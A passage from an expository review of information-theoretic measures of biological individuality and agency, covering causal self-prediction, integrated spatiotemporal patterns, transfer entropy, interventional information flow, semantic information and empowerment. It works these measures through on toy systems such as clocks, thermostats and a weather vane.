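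Bourrat also rejects T(E→S) as a form of individuality, because it describes a relation between environment and system, whereas individuality concerns the system's relation to its own future. Both individuals and things that nobody would count as individuals can have a low value. For example, a device that tosses a coin at every step has a T(E→S) of 0 and no memory. He still considers T(E→S) useful for measuring how sensitive a system is to its surroundings.

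His replacement is a causal version of self-prediction:

Â = I(S'; Ŝ)

The hat on S means that an experimenter sets the system's state. The quantity is much the same as the causal version of A* in *Autonomy*. Bourrat is surprised that Krakauer and colleagues, some of whom wrote that paper, did not use it here.

When nobody can intervene, a researcher may be able to calculate Â from records by adjusting for the environment:

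P(s' | do(s)) = Σ P(e) P(s' | s, e)

where the sum runs over all states e of the environment. Bourrat concludes that in the model of Krakauer and colleagues this adjustment makes Â the same as A, though he adds that the two differ in general. They can in fact differ within that model. Whatever state an experimenter gives the toggle's lamp, a random button leaves it on half the time at the next step, so Â is 0, while A is 1 bit. The adjustment averages the probabilities over the button's states first, and the lamp's opposite effects cancel out. A measures the lamp's influence separately for each state of the button and averages afterwards.

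The clock with the dial has the reverse problem, with an A of 0 and an Â of 1 bit. The adjustment cannot be made there, because the record contains no moment when the clock and dial are out of their usual relation. These cases don't weaken Bourrat's objection to A*, but they mean that a researcher cannot simply compute A and report it as a causal score.

In a more complicated model, he divides the environment into one part that affects the system and another through which the system affects its own future. A researcher should adjust only for the first part, because adjusting for the second would remove an effect that the system has on itself. For the thermostat over two steps, this supports using 0.531 bits, the score with the room free to respond, rather than 0.

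### Enlarging the system

A causal score still needs a boundary. To test one, Krakauer and colleagues move a variable from the environment into the system and see how the scores change. Call that variable D and the remaining environment R, so that E consists of D and R. The larger system's scores are

A* (larger) = A* + I(D'; S | S') + I(S',D'; D | S)

A (larger) = A + I(S'; D | R) + I(D'; S,D | R,S')

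In both formulas, enlarging the boundary adds two terms to the score. Neither term can be negative, so the score never falls and can't show where the boundary should stop. A rabbit together with its field scores at least as high as the rabbit alone, and including the next field can't lower the score either.

Environmental determination can move in either direction:

T (larger) = T − I(S'; D | S) + I(D'; R | S,D,S')

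When the boundary expands to include a new member, that member's influence on the rest of the system no longer counts as external, but any influence the remaining environment has on the new member now does. Krakauer and colleagues suggest that if individuality rises and environmental determination falls, the larger boundary probably captures more of the individual.

This works well for the thermostat, where counting the room as part of the system raises A* and lowers T from 1 bit to 0. It also works for a clock and an unrelated weather vane in the steady wind. Treating the two as one system raises A* from 1 to 1.531 bits, but it also raises T from 0 to 0.469 bits, because the wind affects the vane.

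In other cases, the combined test can set the boundary too wide. An animal's next state depends on its food, its predators and the weather. Adding each of these to the system may remove more outside influence than it introduces, so the boundary could keep moving outwards. Once the system includes everything, no environment is left, T is 0 by definition, and A* and A are at their maximum. Krakauer and colleagues accept that their individuality scores cannot locate a precise boundary without a penalty on the system's size, but they do not specify that penalty.

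Subtracting a fixed penalty for every variable doesn't solve the problem. Suppose two faulty clocks in different houses each have an A* of 0.531 bits, and the pair has 1.062. With a penalty of 0.3 bits per clock, the score is 0.231 for one clock and 0.462 for both. Any penalty small enough to leave one clock with a positive score also lets the score rise when a second clock is added, and then a third, although the clocks have nothing to do with one another.

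Bourrat accounts for size by dividing Â by the system's entropy. He is discussing evolutionary transitions, in which entities such as single cells come to form a larger individual. In his scenario, outside conditions first act as a scaffold, holding together groups that would otherwise fall apart. Over generations, the groups come to maintain themselves. He proposes two criteria for deciding whether a group has become an individual. First, the group's Â divided by its entropy should be at least as high as this ratio was for the original individuals before the transition. Second, the group's Â should vary little when an experimenter changes the environment, which would show that the group no longer needs the scaffold.

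The second criterion addresses a weakness in the original theory, which doesn't test what happens when the surroundings change. But the two faulty clocks together meet both criteria. Each clock passes on 0.531 bits out of 1, the pair passes on 1.062 out of 2, and nothing in either house affects these figures. Two hares on different continents could also meet the first criterion together, if each hare's future depended on its own past to the same degree. Dividing by the entropy removes the advantage that larger systems automatically have, but it doesn't test whether the parts belong together.

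Bourrat acknowledges the related problem that Â cannot distinguish an individual from part of one, such as a tissue or half an organism. He suggests looking for individuals only at the coarsest description at which Â reaches its maximum. But for unrelated clocks, the undivided score grows with every clock added, so the coarsest description would contain them all. He leaves making the condition more precise to future work. He also notes that dividing by the entropy can give very simple systems a high score, and would require a minimum entropy before using the ratio. The perfect clock is one such system, with a ratio of 1.

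Maxwell Ramstead, then at McGill University, thinks the theory leaves out how an organism maintains its own boundary. He told Quanta Magazine that an organism might have no access to these information scores and so could not use them to preserve itself. He was working with the neuroscientist Karl Friston on an alternative based on Friston's free-energy principle. Under this principle, a self-organising system behaves as if it predicts its surroundings and tries to reduce its prediction errors. The boundary in this alternative is a Markov blanket, a set of states that separates inside from outside. Once these states are known, the inside gives no further information about the outside.

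### Looking for patterns first

The unrelated clocks show why we need a test of whether the parts of a candidate belong together. In *Towards information based spatiotemporal patterns as a foundation for agent representation*, Biehl, Ikegami and Polani (2016) proposed one that doesn't require dividing system from environment first. They wanted to represent agents in a simulation of the whole biosphere, and they identified three things that make an agent hard to follow. Its metabolism replaces its particles. It may move and soon leave any fixed region of space. And if the simulation starts slightly differently, the agent may turn up in another place or make another choice.

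Their criticism of Krakauer and his colleagues concerns the third difficulty. A 2014 version of the theory lets the algorithm choose new variables for the individual at every time step, which accounts for metabolism and movement. But the scores are averages over all possible states, so the choice at any given step is the same in every possible history, even though a bacterium that swims left in one history and right in another needs a different boundary in each.

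Biehl and colleagues therefore score individual histories. A spatiotemporal pattern is a set of particular values for particular variables at particular times, and it can cover an agent's whole lifetime. They divide the pattern x into parts x₁, x₂ and so on, and compute

log [ p(x) / (p(x₁) · p(x₂) · …) ]

The result is positive when the whole pattern occurs more often than it would if its parts were independent. A pattern is integrated if the result is positive for every way of dividing it.

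The probability that the faulty clock starts at 0 and then swaps to 1 is 0.5 × 0.9, or 0.45. Independent parts would produce that pair with a probability of 0.25, so its score is log₂(0.45/0.25), or 0.848 bits. The probability that the clock starts at 0 and sticks there is 0.05, which gives a score of −2.322 bits. Only swapping, with its positive score, is an integrated pattern. The clock's A* is 0.531 bits, the average score over all two-step histories, weighted by how often each occurs.

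Two unrelated clocks fail the test. The probability of their joint history equals the product of the probabilities of their separate histories, so the score for dividing the pair into its two clocks is 0. A* and Bourrat's ratio could not give this result. Biehl and colleagues also expect the measure to help distinguish living things from rocks. Half a rock is still a rock and is quite common, whereas half a bacterium is much less likely than a whole one, so a bacterium's parts should be more tightly integrated in space.

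Bourrat's objection applies to this measure too, since it is also based on association. Two identical successive readings from the vane have a joint probability of 0.45 and score 0.848 bits, just like the clock's swap. The wind produced both readings, but the score is the same as if the vane had kept its own state.

Biehl and colleagues ran very small experiments on the Game of Life, using a grid of 4 × 4 cells with opposite edges joined. They gave every starting arrangement the same probability and examined steps 8 to 10. They tested only the finest division of each pattern, in which each cell at each step is a separate part. An integrated pattern must give a positive result for this division, but a positive result does not prove that a pattern is integrated.

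In the first experiment, a grid that stayed blank scored 4.9, while the two highest-scoring patterns reached 81.9 and 85.4. The second experiment followed one history with a moving pattern and searched for the best and worst sets of 14 cells at each step. The best scored 54.4 and the worst 32.5, and the cells in both changed from step to step. The third experiment moved the starting arrangement down by one cell. Keeping the old sets of cells reduced the score from 54.4 to 39.8, and moving them down as well restored it to 54.4.

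The last result follows from the symmetry of the grid, where every cell obeys the same rule, and Biehl and colleagues expected it. It confirms that the measure can follow a pattern from one history to another. None of the experiments shows that the measure finds the boundary of an agent. The best choice of 14 cells leaves out only two of the 16, and the complete grid scored slightly higher in the same history, at 55.0. Biehl and colleagues had hoped to recover familiar Game of Life patterns, but on such a small grid at most one cell separates any two others, so all the cells strongly affect one another. They call the results inconclusive on whether the method tracks structures that matter for agents. Larger grids quickly become impractical, because a 4 × 4 grid has 65,536 possible states and a 5 × 5 grid has more than 33 million.

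Biehl extended the idea in his doctoral thesis, *Formal approaches to a definition of agents*, which examined integrated patterns as candidate entities in small Markov chains, processes whose next state depends only on the present one. *Action and perception for spatiotemporal patterns* (2017) defined actions and perceptions for such patterns, including gliders. Its definition of perception gives a unique answer only if the entities do not interpenetrate. The paper left goal-directedness for later work.

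### From models to living things

Krakauer, Bourrat and Biehl, each with colleagues, worked with formulas and small models, and none of their papers reports a score calculated from measurements of a living thing. In a 2020 Quanta Magazine article about their theory, Krakauer and his colleagues acknowledged that they were nowhere close to useful algorithms for applying it.

That article comes closest to an application in its discussion of rangeomorphs, fernlike Ediacaran animals that could grow more than six feet tall. Scientists once took them for colonies because they resemble sea pens, which consist of many small polyps. Later researchers proposed that a single individual could have grown into the same shape. Jennifer Hoyal Cuthill of the University of Essex studies their branching form as a record of growth and of conditions in the surrounding water. She sees traces of both organismal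 individuality and environmental determination in it, but she used the theory's terms to describe the fossils and had not calculated its scores. Krakauer and colleagues require consistent measurements of the same variables over time, such as the firing rates of neurons or the numbers of organisms in a population. A single fossil frond preserves only one history of growth, which is too little to estimate how probable that history was.

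## Does it matter whether more information flows in or out?

The three individuality scores concern the system's own next state, so they leave out whatever the system does to its surroundings. Transfer entropy can measure information flow in both directions. A researcher computes it once from environment to system and once from system to environment, then compares the two values.

Schreiber, in *Measuring Information Transfer*, introduced the quantity in 2000 to correct a fault in an older method, which took the mutual information between one series and a delayed copy of another. Two people in different cities who both get up at sunrise have correlated routines, and the correlation survives if someone shifts one diary by an hour, although neither person affects the other. Schreiber's remedy was to ask what a source adds for someone who already knows the target's own past:

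T(E→S) = H(S' | S⁽ᵏ⁾) − H(S' | S⁽ᵏ⁾, E⁽ˡ⁾)

Here S⁽ᵏ⁾ is the system's last k states, including the present one, and E⁽ˡ⁾ is the environment's last l states. When k = l = 1, this is I(S'; E | S). Swapping S and E gives T(S→E). Schreiber notes that researchers usually keep l at 1 to save computation.

Schreiber tried transfer entropy on the heart rate and breathing of a sleeping patient with sleep apnoea, a disorder in which breathing repeatedly stops. The delayed mutual information was almost the same in both directions, but transfer entropy was higher from heart to breath. This fits how the patient breathed, in bursts that seemed to begin when the heart rate crossed a threshold. Schreiber adds that both signals could have been responding to something else.

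For Gaussian variables, transfer entropy is half the Granger causality when both are in natural units, so researchers can estimate it by regression, as with G-autonomy. Barnett and colleagues warn that sorting the data into bins and counting, the simplest way to estimate transfer entropy without the Gaussian assumption, often fails to converge on the right value. But regression finds no effect of the toggle's button on the lamp.

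### More out than in

A simple test of agency would be whether a system sends more information into its environment than it receives. The idea is attractive because it seems to separate things that act from things that merely react. With histories of one step, the test systems score as follows, in bits:

| System | In, T(E→S) | Out, T(S→E) | Out minus in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Weather vane | 0.469 | 0 | −0.469 |
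| Toggle | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Thermostat, either kind | 1 | 0.531 | −0.469 |

None of them passes. The thermostat controls the room and the vane controls nothing, yet both count as driven by their environment by the same amount, 0.469 bits.

Longer histories make this worse. Lizier and Prokopenko recommend using as much of the target's past as possible, so that information already in that past doesn't count as transfer. The heater's present state is always the opposite of the room's temperature one step ago, so an observer who knows the room's last two temperatures knows what the heater is doing now. T(S→E) therefore falls from 0.531 bits to 0, which would mean that the heater has no influence on the room it heats. The flow in the other direction also falls, from 1 bit to 0.469, because the room's present temperature can be predicted from the heater's own record nine times in ten. The remaining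 0.469 bits are information about when the heating failed.

The thermostat therefore fails the test because the room is noisier than it is. If instead the room always followed the heater but the thermostat misread the room one time in ten, then with one-step histories the thermostat would send 1 bit and receive 0.531 bits. It would pass the test and count as an agent, even though it would be worse at its job. A machine that tosses a coin at every step, with a dial that shows the result one step later, scores even higher because it sends 1 bit and receives none.

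The test also always gives the environment the opposite result, because one side's outflow is the other side's inflow. The wind therefore passes by the same 0.469 bits that the vane fails by. The toggle's button passes by one bit, and any source of random events that something else responds to would also pass.

### Closure, and whether it shows a model

If receiving more than one sends is no sign of passivity, perhaps the inflow is worth examining alone. A system is informationally closed when T(E→S) is 0. The clock meets this condition trivially, because its environment is a series of coin tosses that have nothing to do with it. Bertschinger and Olbrich wanted to pick out the more interesting case of a system that is closed even though the environment's state does carry information about what the system will do next. As Albantakis explains, they measured this non-trivial closure by subtracting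 one autonomy score from the other:

A* − A = I(S'; E) − T(E→S)

The right-hand side is the total information that the environment's state provides about the system's next state, minus the part that the system's present state did not already contain. This difference is meant to capture how far the system models its environment. Albantakis mentions that other researchers have since proposed linking it to a system's capacity for consciousness.

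The vane's score is 0.531 bits, the highest of the test systems. The clock and both thermostats score 0, and the toggle scores −1 because its lamp and button determine the next state only in combination. The vane receives 0.469 bits at every step, so a positive score doesn't require closure, and Albantakis accordingly advises against using the difference as a substitute for the closure condition. A positive score doesn't require much of a model either. The vane holds information about the present wind only because it reflects the earlier wind, which tends to persist.

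A tide clock makes a better case for the claim. Its hand turns in time with the tides, so once someone has set it correctly, it keeps showing high and low water without any connection to the sea. If we reduce the clock and the tide to one bit each, they alternate in step. The clock's A* is 1 bit, its A is 0 and T(E→S) is 0, so it is completely closed and has the maximum non-trivial closure of 1 bit. It seems reasonable to say that the clock models the tide, and much harder to believe that the sea models the clock, yet the calculation gives the same result with the labels exchanged. The clock is a model because someone built and set it to match the tide, and the score does not include that history.

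There is also a conflict between being closed and keeping a model accurate. If a child turns the hand of the tide clock, the clock will be wrong until somebody corrects it. A system that corrected itself by checking the water level would need some information to flow in.

### Two units that copy each other

Closure has a more serious problem when two things influence each other strongly and regularly. For example, two one-bit units that start in opposite states and copy each other at every step will both alternate between 0 and 1. Each unit's present state perfectly predicts its next one, so the other unit's state adds no information and the transfer entropy is 0 in both directions. Each unit is informationally closed, with a non-trivial closure of 1 bit, even though its next state comes entirely from the other. If an experimenter sets one unit to 0 or 1 with equal probability, the other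 unit's next state carries one bit of information about that choice.

Schreiber found a similar pattern in a row of coupled equations. At one coupling strength, the row settled into a cycle with a period of two. The mutual information between neighbours was 1 bit, but the transfer entropy was 0. Schreiber considered a transfer entropy of 0 the desired result because a process that only repeats itself produces no new information to pass on. That is a fair answer to a question about prediction, but a researcher who wants to know whether the two units depend on each other needs a different measure.

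The interventional information flow that Lizier and Prokopenko used on their cellular automaton is one. Its inventors, Ay and Polani, compare the problem in *Information flows in causal networks* to tracing water through a river system with dye. The tracer has to be something the river doesn't already contain, and for information, that means a value chosen independently of everything else in the system. The comparison goes only so far, because amounts of water add up and amounts of information do not, so a small injection of noise is a poor guide to the undisturbed flow. Their measure therefore uses the mechanisms themselves. For the flow from X to Y with Z held fixed, a researcher sets Z to a value z, sets X to each of its values x in turn, and finds the probability of each outcome y. The flow is the average of

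log₂ [ P(y | do(x), do(z)) / Σ P(x* | do(z)) · P(y | do(x*), do(z)) ]

where the sum runs over all the values x* that X could have taken. The top line is the probability of the outcome after this particular setting of X, and the bottom line is its probability averaged over all settings. If X makes no difference, the two are equal and the logarithm is 0. The averages use the frequencies of z in normal running and of x with Z set to z.

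One of their examples shows that observation alone can miss an influence. In everyday terms, two clerks each write down the result of a coin toss, and an alarm sounds if their notes differ. The clerks never make mistakes, so the alarm never sounds, and observation reveals no link between coin and alarm. But if someone fixes the second clerk's note in advance, the coin toss determines whether the alarm sounds, and the information flow from coin to alarm is 1 bit.

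In a second example, two mechanisms produce identical records. Suppose one printer always prints the first clerk's note. Another prints it only if the second clerk's note agrees and otherwise prints 0 or 1 at random. Since the notes always agree, the printouts are the same. But if the second note is held fixed while the first is varied, the flow from the first note is 1 bit for the first printer and about 0.31 bits for the second, which prints at random when the notes disagree. The record of the two copying units also contains only two of the four possible combinations of states, so the exoplanet visitors could not work out the flow without disturbing something.

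The measure gives 1 bit in each direction for the copying units, and 0.531 bits for the thermostat's influence on the room if the researcher holds only the present temperature fixed. As Lizier and Prokopenko explain, measuring a direct flow requires holding fixed only the other variables that directly affect the outcome, so the researcher can ignore the room's earlier temperatures. If the temperature one step earlier were also fixed, the flow would return to 0, because the heater would have only one possible state and there would be no other to compare it with. The wind's influence on the vane rises from 0.469 bits to 1 bit, since the vane copies the wind whether or not the wind has changed.

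But the proposed test of agency works no better with these figures. The thermostat still fails, because it receives 1 bit and sends 0.531. The perfect clock with a dial that copies it had a transfer entropy of 0 in both directions, but it now sends 1 bit and receives none, so it passes. Intervention corrects the measurement of influence, but even a clock with a dial can send more influence than it receives.

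### How much a correlation can hide

Two units in perfect opposition are an extreme case. Cattafesta, Dawson and Srivastava (2026), in *Correlation-induced suppression of Granger causality and Gaussian transfer entropy*, worked out what happens in between. They considered a receiver x that depends on its own past and on a source y:

x' = a·x + c·y + noise

They measured the direct response as R = c² · var(y) / var(noise), which compares the effect of a typical fluctuation in y with the background noise. Granger causality, expressed as the relative increase in prediction error when a researcher leaves out y, is then

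G = R · (1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation between x and y. The reason is that the regression without y doesn't remove all of y's influence. As far as x and y vary together, x can stand in for y, and the regression credits that part to x's own past. For Gaussian variables the transfer entropy is ½ log₂(1 + G). If R is 3, a source uncorrelated with the receiver has a transfer entropy of 1 bit. At a correlation of 0.9, the same link scores only 0.325 bits, and as the correlation approaches 1 the score goes to 0.

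They applied a version for many variables to brain scans of ten people at rest, with each brain divided into 80 regions. Granger causality was 39.4 per cent below the direct response when the regressions included only the receiving region, and 73.0 per cent below when they also included all the other regions. The direct response comes from a linear model fitted to the same recordings, not from disturbing a brain, so it is only as accurate as that model.

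This kind of suppression matters for a measure of agency because a system that tracks its environment closely is highly correlated with it. As the tracking improves, the system's measured inflow shrinks, and the system can appear independent of the environment it is following.

Transfer entropy still has the advantage of showing where something is travelling, which the interventional measure could not do. In the cellular automaton, transfer entropy was high in the gliders, in the direction they moved, which distinguished them from the repeating background. The interventional flow was about as high in the background as in the gliders, since every cell obeys the same rule. Lizier and Prokopenko suggest using the interventional measure first, to find which variables affect which, and then transfer entropy, to see how the system uses those links.

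### Influence that belongs to nobody in particular

James, Barnett and Crutchfield (2015), in *Information Flows?*, object to the word "transfer". They say information flows from X to Y only if some information now in Y was caused solely by X's past. Their first example follows the same rule as the toggle, whose one bit can be credited to the button or the lamp, depending on which the researcher considers first. They conclude that the bit comes from both together, and that transfer entropy overestimates the flow by crediting all of it to the button.

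In their second example, transfer entropy underestimates the flow. The example works like the lamp that lights up when two coins land differently. The transfer entropy from either coin to the lamp is 0, and it rises to 1 bit only if the researcher conditions on the other coin. A researcher who tested an animal's surroundings one variable at a time could therefore find no inflow, even if those variables together determined everything the animal did.

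Conditioning on a variable subtracts its influence, but it also adds the information that the sources provide only in combination. They blame a common reading of conditional mutual information that overlooks this addition. They conjecture that Ay and Polani's measure has the same defect, and the toggle example supports this. With the lamp's present state held fixed, 1 bit flows from the button to the lamp's next state. With the button held fixed, 1 bit flows from the lamp's present state to its next one. The total flow into the lamp is therefore 2 bits, although the lamp can hold only 1.

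How serious this problem is depends on how the number is used. Pressing the button always changes the lamp, so 1 bit is a correct measure of that influence. But the proposed test of agency adds up inflows and outflows as if they were amounts of a substance, which makes the number misleading. *Information Flows?* suggests counting only the information unique to one source, but that amount depends on how the information is decomposed, and there is no settled way to do this. *Quantifying causal influences* (2012) proposes conditions that any measure of causal strength should satisfy, and shows that transfer entropy and interventional information flow both violate them in networks of three or fewer variables. Its own measure is how much the probabilities across the whole network shift when the links under study are corrupted.

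### Bits that matter to the system

All these measures give every bit equal weight. A bacterium might receive one bit about where its food is and a thousand about the pattern of ripples overhead, and the total would be 1,001. Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, propose counting only the information that a system needs to keep existing, which they call semantic information.

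Kolchinsky and Wolpert's method is to destroy the correlations between a system and its environment and see whether the system fares worse. If rocks from many fields are swapped at random, a year later they will have crumbled no more than if they had stayed in place. Hurricanes swapped between stretches of warm ocean under cool air will be much the same an hour later as if they had not been moved. But birds that have hidden food for the winter will be more likely to starve if each is moved to another bird's forest. The birds had information about their surroundings that helped keep them alive, while the rocks and hurricanes had little or none. The method therefore excludes the stone, which tied with the clock on self-prediction, and the hurricane, which Ramstead wanted a measure to distinguish from living things. However, Kolchinsky and Wolpert reasoned these cases out and did not calculate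 them.

To put a number on the harm, they need a measure of how well a system is surviving, which they call its viability. They use the negative of the system's entropy at some later time τ:

V = −H(S at time τ)

An organism is alive in only a tiny fraction of the ways its matter could be arranged, so if its entropy is high, it is probably dead. The value of the information is the organism's viability with the correlations intact minus its viability after scrambling them. This value can be negative, as for a mutant bacterium that senses food and swims away from it.

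Scrambling all the information shows that some of it matters, but not which part. Kolchinsky and Wolpert therefore also scramble only part of it, by making the system unable to distinguish certain states of the environment. They look for the partial scrambling that removes the most information without changing the system's viability. The information that remains is the semantic information.

Their worked example is a simulated forager in a world of five places in a row. Food is equally likely to be in any one of them, and the forager starts in the middle, knowing where the food is. It moves towards the food and eats as soon as it is within one place of it. If it goes too long without eating, it enters a high-entropy state that stands for death, from which it has almost no chance of returning. At the start, the forager has log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits, of information about the food's location, but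 only 1.37 bits of this are semantic. The forager can eat at once if the food is in any of the three middle places, so it needs to know only whether the food is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere in between.

Scrambling all 2.32 bits lowers the forager's viability by 22.1 bits after five steps, about 9.5 times the amount of information scrambled. This ratio has no upper limit. Kolchinsky and Wolpert imagine a hamburger that contains a million joules and is in one of two places, and an agent that has time to visit only one. Acquiring the one bit that identifies the right place can take as little as 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature, and an agent without it gets half a million joules less on average.

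The forager had its information from the start, whereas most organisms have to keep collecting it. For these, Kolchinsky and Wolpert leave the starting conditions alone and scramble the flow of information from environment to system, measured by transfer entropy, at every step. The environment still responds to the system as before. They define what the system has observed as the part of this inflow that its survival depends on. They point out that outflow can matter in the same way. The direction of a flow therefore does not determine whether it serves the system. For example, a person with diabetes may wear a device that reads their blood glucose and delivers insulin. The device is part of the environment, and the person's life may depend on information that flows out to it.

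They therefore suggest defining a physical system as an autonomous agent to the extent that it has a large amount of semantic information. They also suggest finding agents automatically by searching for the boundary, time scale and starting conditions that make this amount largest. They have not carried out such a search and leave open which of their several quantities it should maximise.

The one-bit systems all score 0 under this definition. Each is in either state half the time, with or without its correlations, so scrambling cannot raise its entropy. That is sensible for the vane, whose 0.531 bits about the present wind don't benefit it. The thermostat's zero is less satisfactory. Suppose the room's pipes burst after three cold steps in a row. With the thermostat working, any given run of three steps is all cold with probability 0.025. If the heater switches at random instead, the probability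 is 0.125. The heater's information about the room helps protect the pipes, but the heater's own entropy doesn't reflect this. A researcher who defined viability as intact pipes would find that the same information matters.

Kolchinsky and Wolpert acknowledge that the researcher chooses the viability function, which brings back something close to an assumed goal. They argue that survival is a much weaker assumption than a particular goal, because it applies to any physical system and nearly every goal requires it. Some goals do not, however. A honeybee that detects an intruder can die from stinging it. Scrambling the bee's information about the intruder would have kept the bee alive, so that information has negative value for the bee, as information about food does for the bacterium that swims away from it. If the system is the whole colony, the bee's information may have positive value.

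## How much can the system change what it will sense?

Empowerment is the largest amount of information that a system's actions could put into its own later sensor readings. It measures the influence available to a system, whether or not the system uses it. For example, a driver on a straight motorway may hold the steering wheel still for an hour. Because the wheel's position never varies, it carries no information about the car's direction, and the measured information flow from steering would be zero. Empowerment still includes the driver's influence, because the driver could turn the wheel at any moment.

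Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced the measure in *Empowerment* (2005) because they wanted one quantity that any animal or robot could use to decide which situations to prefer. Things as different as sugar around a bacterium, a chimpanzee's rank in its group and money in a bank account all give whoever has them more options. Players of the board game Othello use a similar rule of thumb when they count the moves open to them.

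### Options as the capacity of a channel

Several actions may have the same result, so counting actions doesn't measure how much an agent can change what it will sense. Whether two results are the same also depends on which sensors register them. A reader who turns a page with the left hand or the right sees the same page afterwards, but the two movements feel different. Klyubin and colleagues compare results using only the agent's own sensors. If a person's action makes a neuron fire but only a surgeon can see it firing, the person has no empowerment over that neuron.

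They treat everything between actions and sensors as a communication channel. Let X be a sequence of n actions and Y the sensor reading n steps later. The channel is a table with one row for each possible sequence, giving the probability of every reading. Empowerment is the capacity of this channel:

Empowerment = max I(X; Y)

where the maximum runs over all ways of choosing the actions. If every sequence leads to the same readings with the same probabilities, empowerment is 0. If the agent can reliably bring about either of two readings, it is at least 1 bit.

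Empowerment is calculated using the action probabilities that maximize the information flow from actions to later sensor readings, so it doesn't depend on how the agent usually acts. *Keep Your Options Open* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2008) compares this to removing the agent's controller and studying the "empty shell" that is left. Interventional information flow, by contrast, weights each action by how often the agent normally takes it.

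The table usually depends on the agent's starting situation and on whether the agent knows it. Suppose a person operates the toggle's button and looks at the lamp one step later. If they know whether the lamp is on now, they can decide whether it will be on next, so they have 1 bit of empowerment. If they don't know, and on and off are equally likely, the lamp ends up on half the time whether or not they press, so their empowerment is 0. Klyubin and colleagues call the first value contextual, and average it over the possible situations, weighted by how often each occurs. They call the second value context-free, and it is never higher than the contextual average. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, similarly distinguish an agent's current empowerment from its average over all states of the world.

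### Finding the best mix of actions

An agent on a square grid can move one cell in any of four directions or stay where it is at each step, and it senses its exact position. Away from the edges, it can reach 13 cells in two steps, so its two-step empowerment is log₂ 13, or 3.70 bits. In a corner it can reach only 6 cells, which gives 2.58 bits.

If the agent chooses among the 25 two-move sequences with equal probability, its final position carries 3.54 bits about the sequence. This is less than the full 3.70 bits because some cells are more likely than others. Five of the sequences return the agent to its starting cell, while only one takes it two cells north. To reach 3.70 bits, the agent must choose sequences with probabilities that make all 13 cells equally likely.

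When actions have uncertain results, the right proportions are harder to see. Researchers find them with the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm, which Richard Blahut and Suguru Arimoto published separately in 1972. It starts with any mix of sequences that includes them all and works out how distinctive the result of each one is:

D(x) = Σ p(y | x) log₂ [ p(y | x) / p(y) ]

Here p(y) is the overall probability of reading y under the current mix. The algorithm then multiplies the probability of each sequence by 2 to the power D(x), rescales the probabilities to add up to 1, and starts again. This shifts probability from redundant sequences to those with distinctive results.

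On the open grid, D is 2.32 bits for a sequence that returns to the start and 4.64 bits for the one that goes two cells north. The algorithm therefore multiplies the probability of the returning sequence by 5 and that of the northward one by 25. The five sequences that return to the start now have the same total weight as the one that goes two cells north, and after one round all 13 cells are equally likely. Noisy channels usually take many rounds. At each round the capacity lies between the average of D and its largest value, so a researcher can stop when the two are close enough. On the grid they start at 3.54 and 4.64 bits, and both equal 3.70 after one round.

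The size of the table makes the capacity hard to calculate exactly. Ten moves on the grid already give 9,765,625 possible sequences. A language-model agent's actions are pieces of text, so researchers have to estimate the capacity.

### Boxes, mazes and evolved sensors

In the first experiments, which used the same five moves, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (*All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*) placed a box on an open grid and computed the agent's five-step empowerment around it. Without a box, the agent could reach 61 cells, which gives 5.93 bits everywhere. An immovable box lowered empowerment nearby, to as little as 5.86 bits, because it blocked some paths. A pushable box raised it to as much as 7.79 bits, because the agent could choose where the box ended up as well as its own position. When the agent could not sense the pushable box, its empowerment returned to 5.93 bits everywhere.

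They also tried a maze of 10 × 10 cells. One-step empowerment ranged from 1 bit in a dead end, where the agent could only stay or go back, to 2.32 bits in a cell with no walls. Over ten steps it ranged from 4.50 to 6.41 bits, and at the highest value the agent could reach 85 of the 100 cells. Cells with high ten-step empowerment tended to have a short average distance to the rest of the maze. Klyubin and colleagues point out that this relationship would no longer hold if a predator entered the maze. A dead agent's actions all have the same effect, so its empowerment is 0, and cells near the predator would score lower even if they were central.

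*Empowerment* describes a computer search for the best sensor for an agent. The agent moved on a grid with a signal source at its centre, and its sensor reported which of up to 20 sampling points around the agent received the strongest signal. The search selected the sensors with the highest four-step empowerment, after a small penalty for each sampling point. When the agent started at the source, the best sensors reached 4.32 bits, the maximum for 20 points, and showed roughly how far and in which direction the agent had moved. When it started 20 cells away along both axes, the best value was 2.81 bits, and the sensor showed only the direction of the source.

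In a second search, Klyubin and colleagues fixed the sensor, which distinguished 16 directions, and varied the moves. Close to the source, four kinds of jump were enough to control the sensor completely, which gives an empowerment of 4 bits. An agent that started 20 cells away and could jump at most four cells in each direction could not reach the other side of the source in four steps. The search then cut the agent's repertoire to two or three kinds of jump, with an empowerment of 2.81 bits. When they allowed longer jumps, empowerment rose to 4 bits in all six places they tested.

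Because both searches selected for empowerment itself, they show what a body with high empowerment looks like in a given place, but not that natural selection favours such bodies. Salge and colleagues suggest a better test: evolving agents for some other purpose and seeing whether their empowerment rises as a by-product.

### The thermostat that never switches off

Empowerment can serve as a test of agency on the one-bit systems if we treat the system's state S as the action and the environment's next state as the reading. The clock, the weather vane and the toggle score 0, because nothing they do affects the coin, the wind or the person at the button. Both thermostats score 0.531 bits, the capacity of a binary channel that flips its input one time in ten. Longer sequences of actions don't change the thermostats' score, because the room's temperature depends only on the heater's latest state.

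Transfer entropy from system to environment gave the same figures with one-step histories, but the thermostat's figure fell to 0 with longer histories. Empowerment avoids this problem because it does not depend on how predictable the heater is.

However, empowerment ignores how the system actually behaves. Suppose a thermostat gets stuck and keeps the heater on whatever the temperature. It no longer regulates anything, and its present state gives no information about the next temperature. But if someone switched the heater off, the room would still become cold nine times in ten. The channel from heater to room is unchanged, so the stuck thermostat has the same empowerment as a working one, 0.531 bits.

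The exoplanet visitors could not calculate this score from a record of the stuck thermostat, because the record would contain no moment when the heater was off. They would have to switch the heater off themselves, or know from elsewhere how rooms behave without heating. The score would then depend on the heater and the room, but not on the thermostat's own rule.

### Finding control where there is none

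*To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (Tsiokos, 2026) describes two mistakes researchers can make with empowerment. The paper is a preprint by a single independent author, but its examples are simple enough to check.

A system's state can change all the time without the system having any control over what it will sense. If it has only one possible action, its channel has a single row and its empowerment is 0 over any number of steps. The clock whose dial copies its state one step late is an example. When a researcher sets the clock by hand, the dial follows, and the clock seems to have 1 bit of empowerment, more than the thermostat, but only if the researcher's settings are counted as the clock's actions. If the clock can only tick, its channel has one row and its empowerment is 0.

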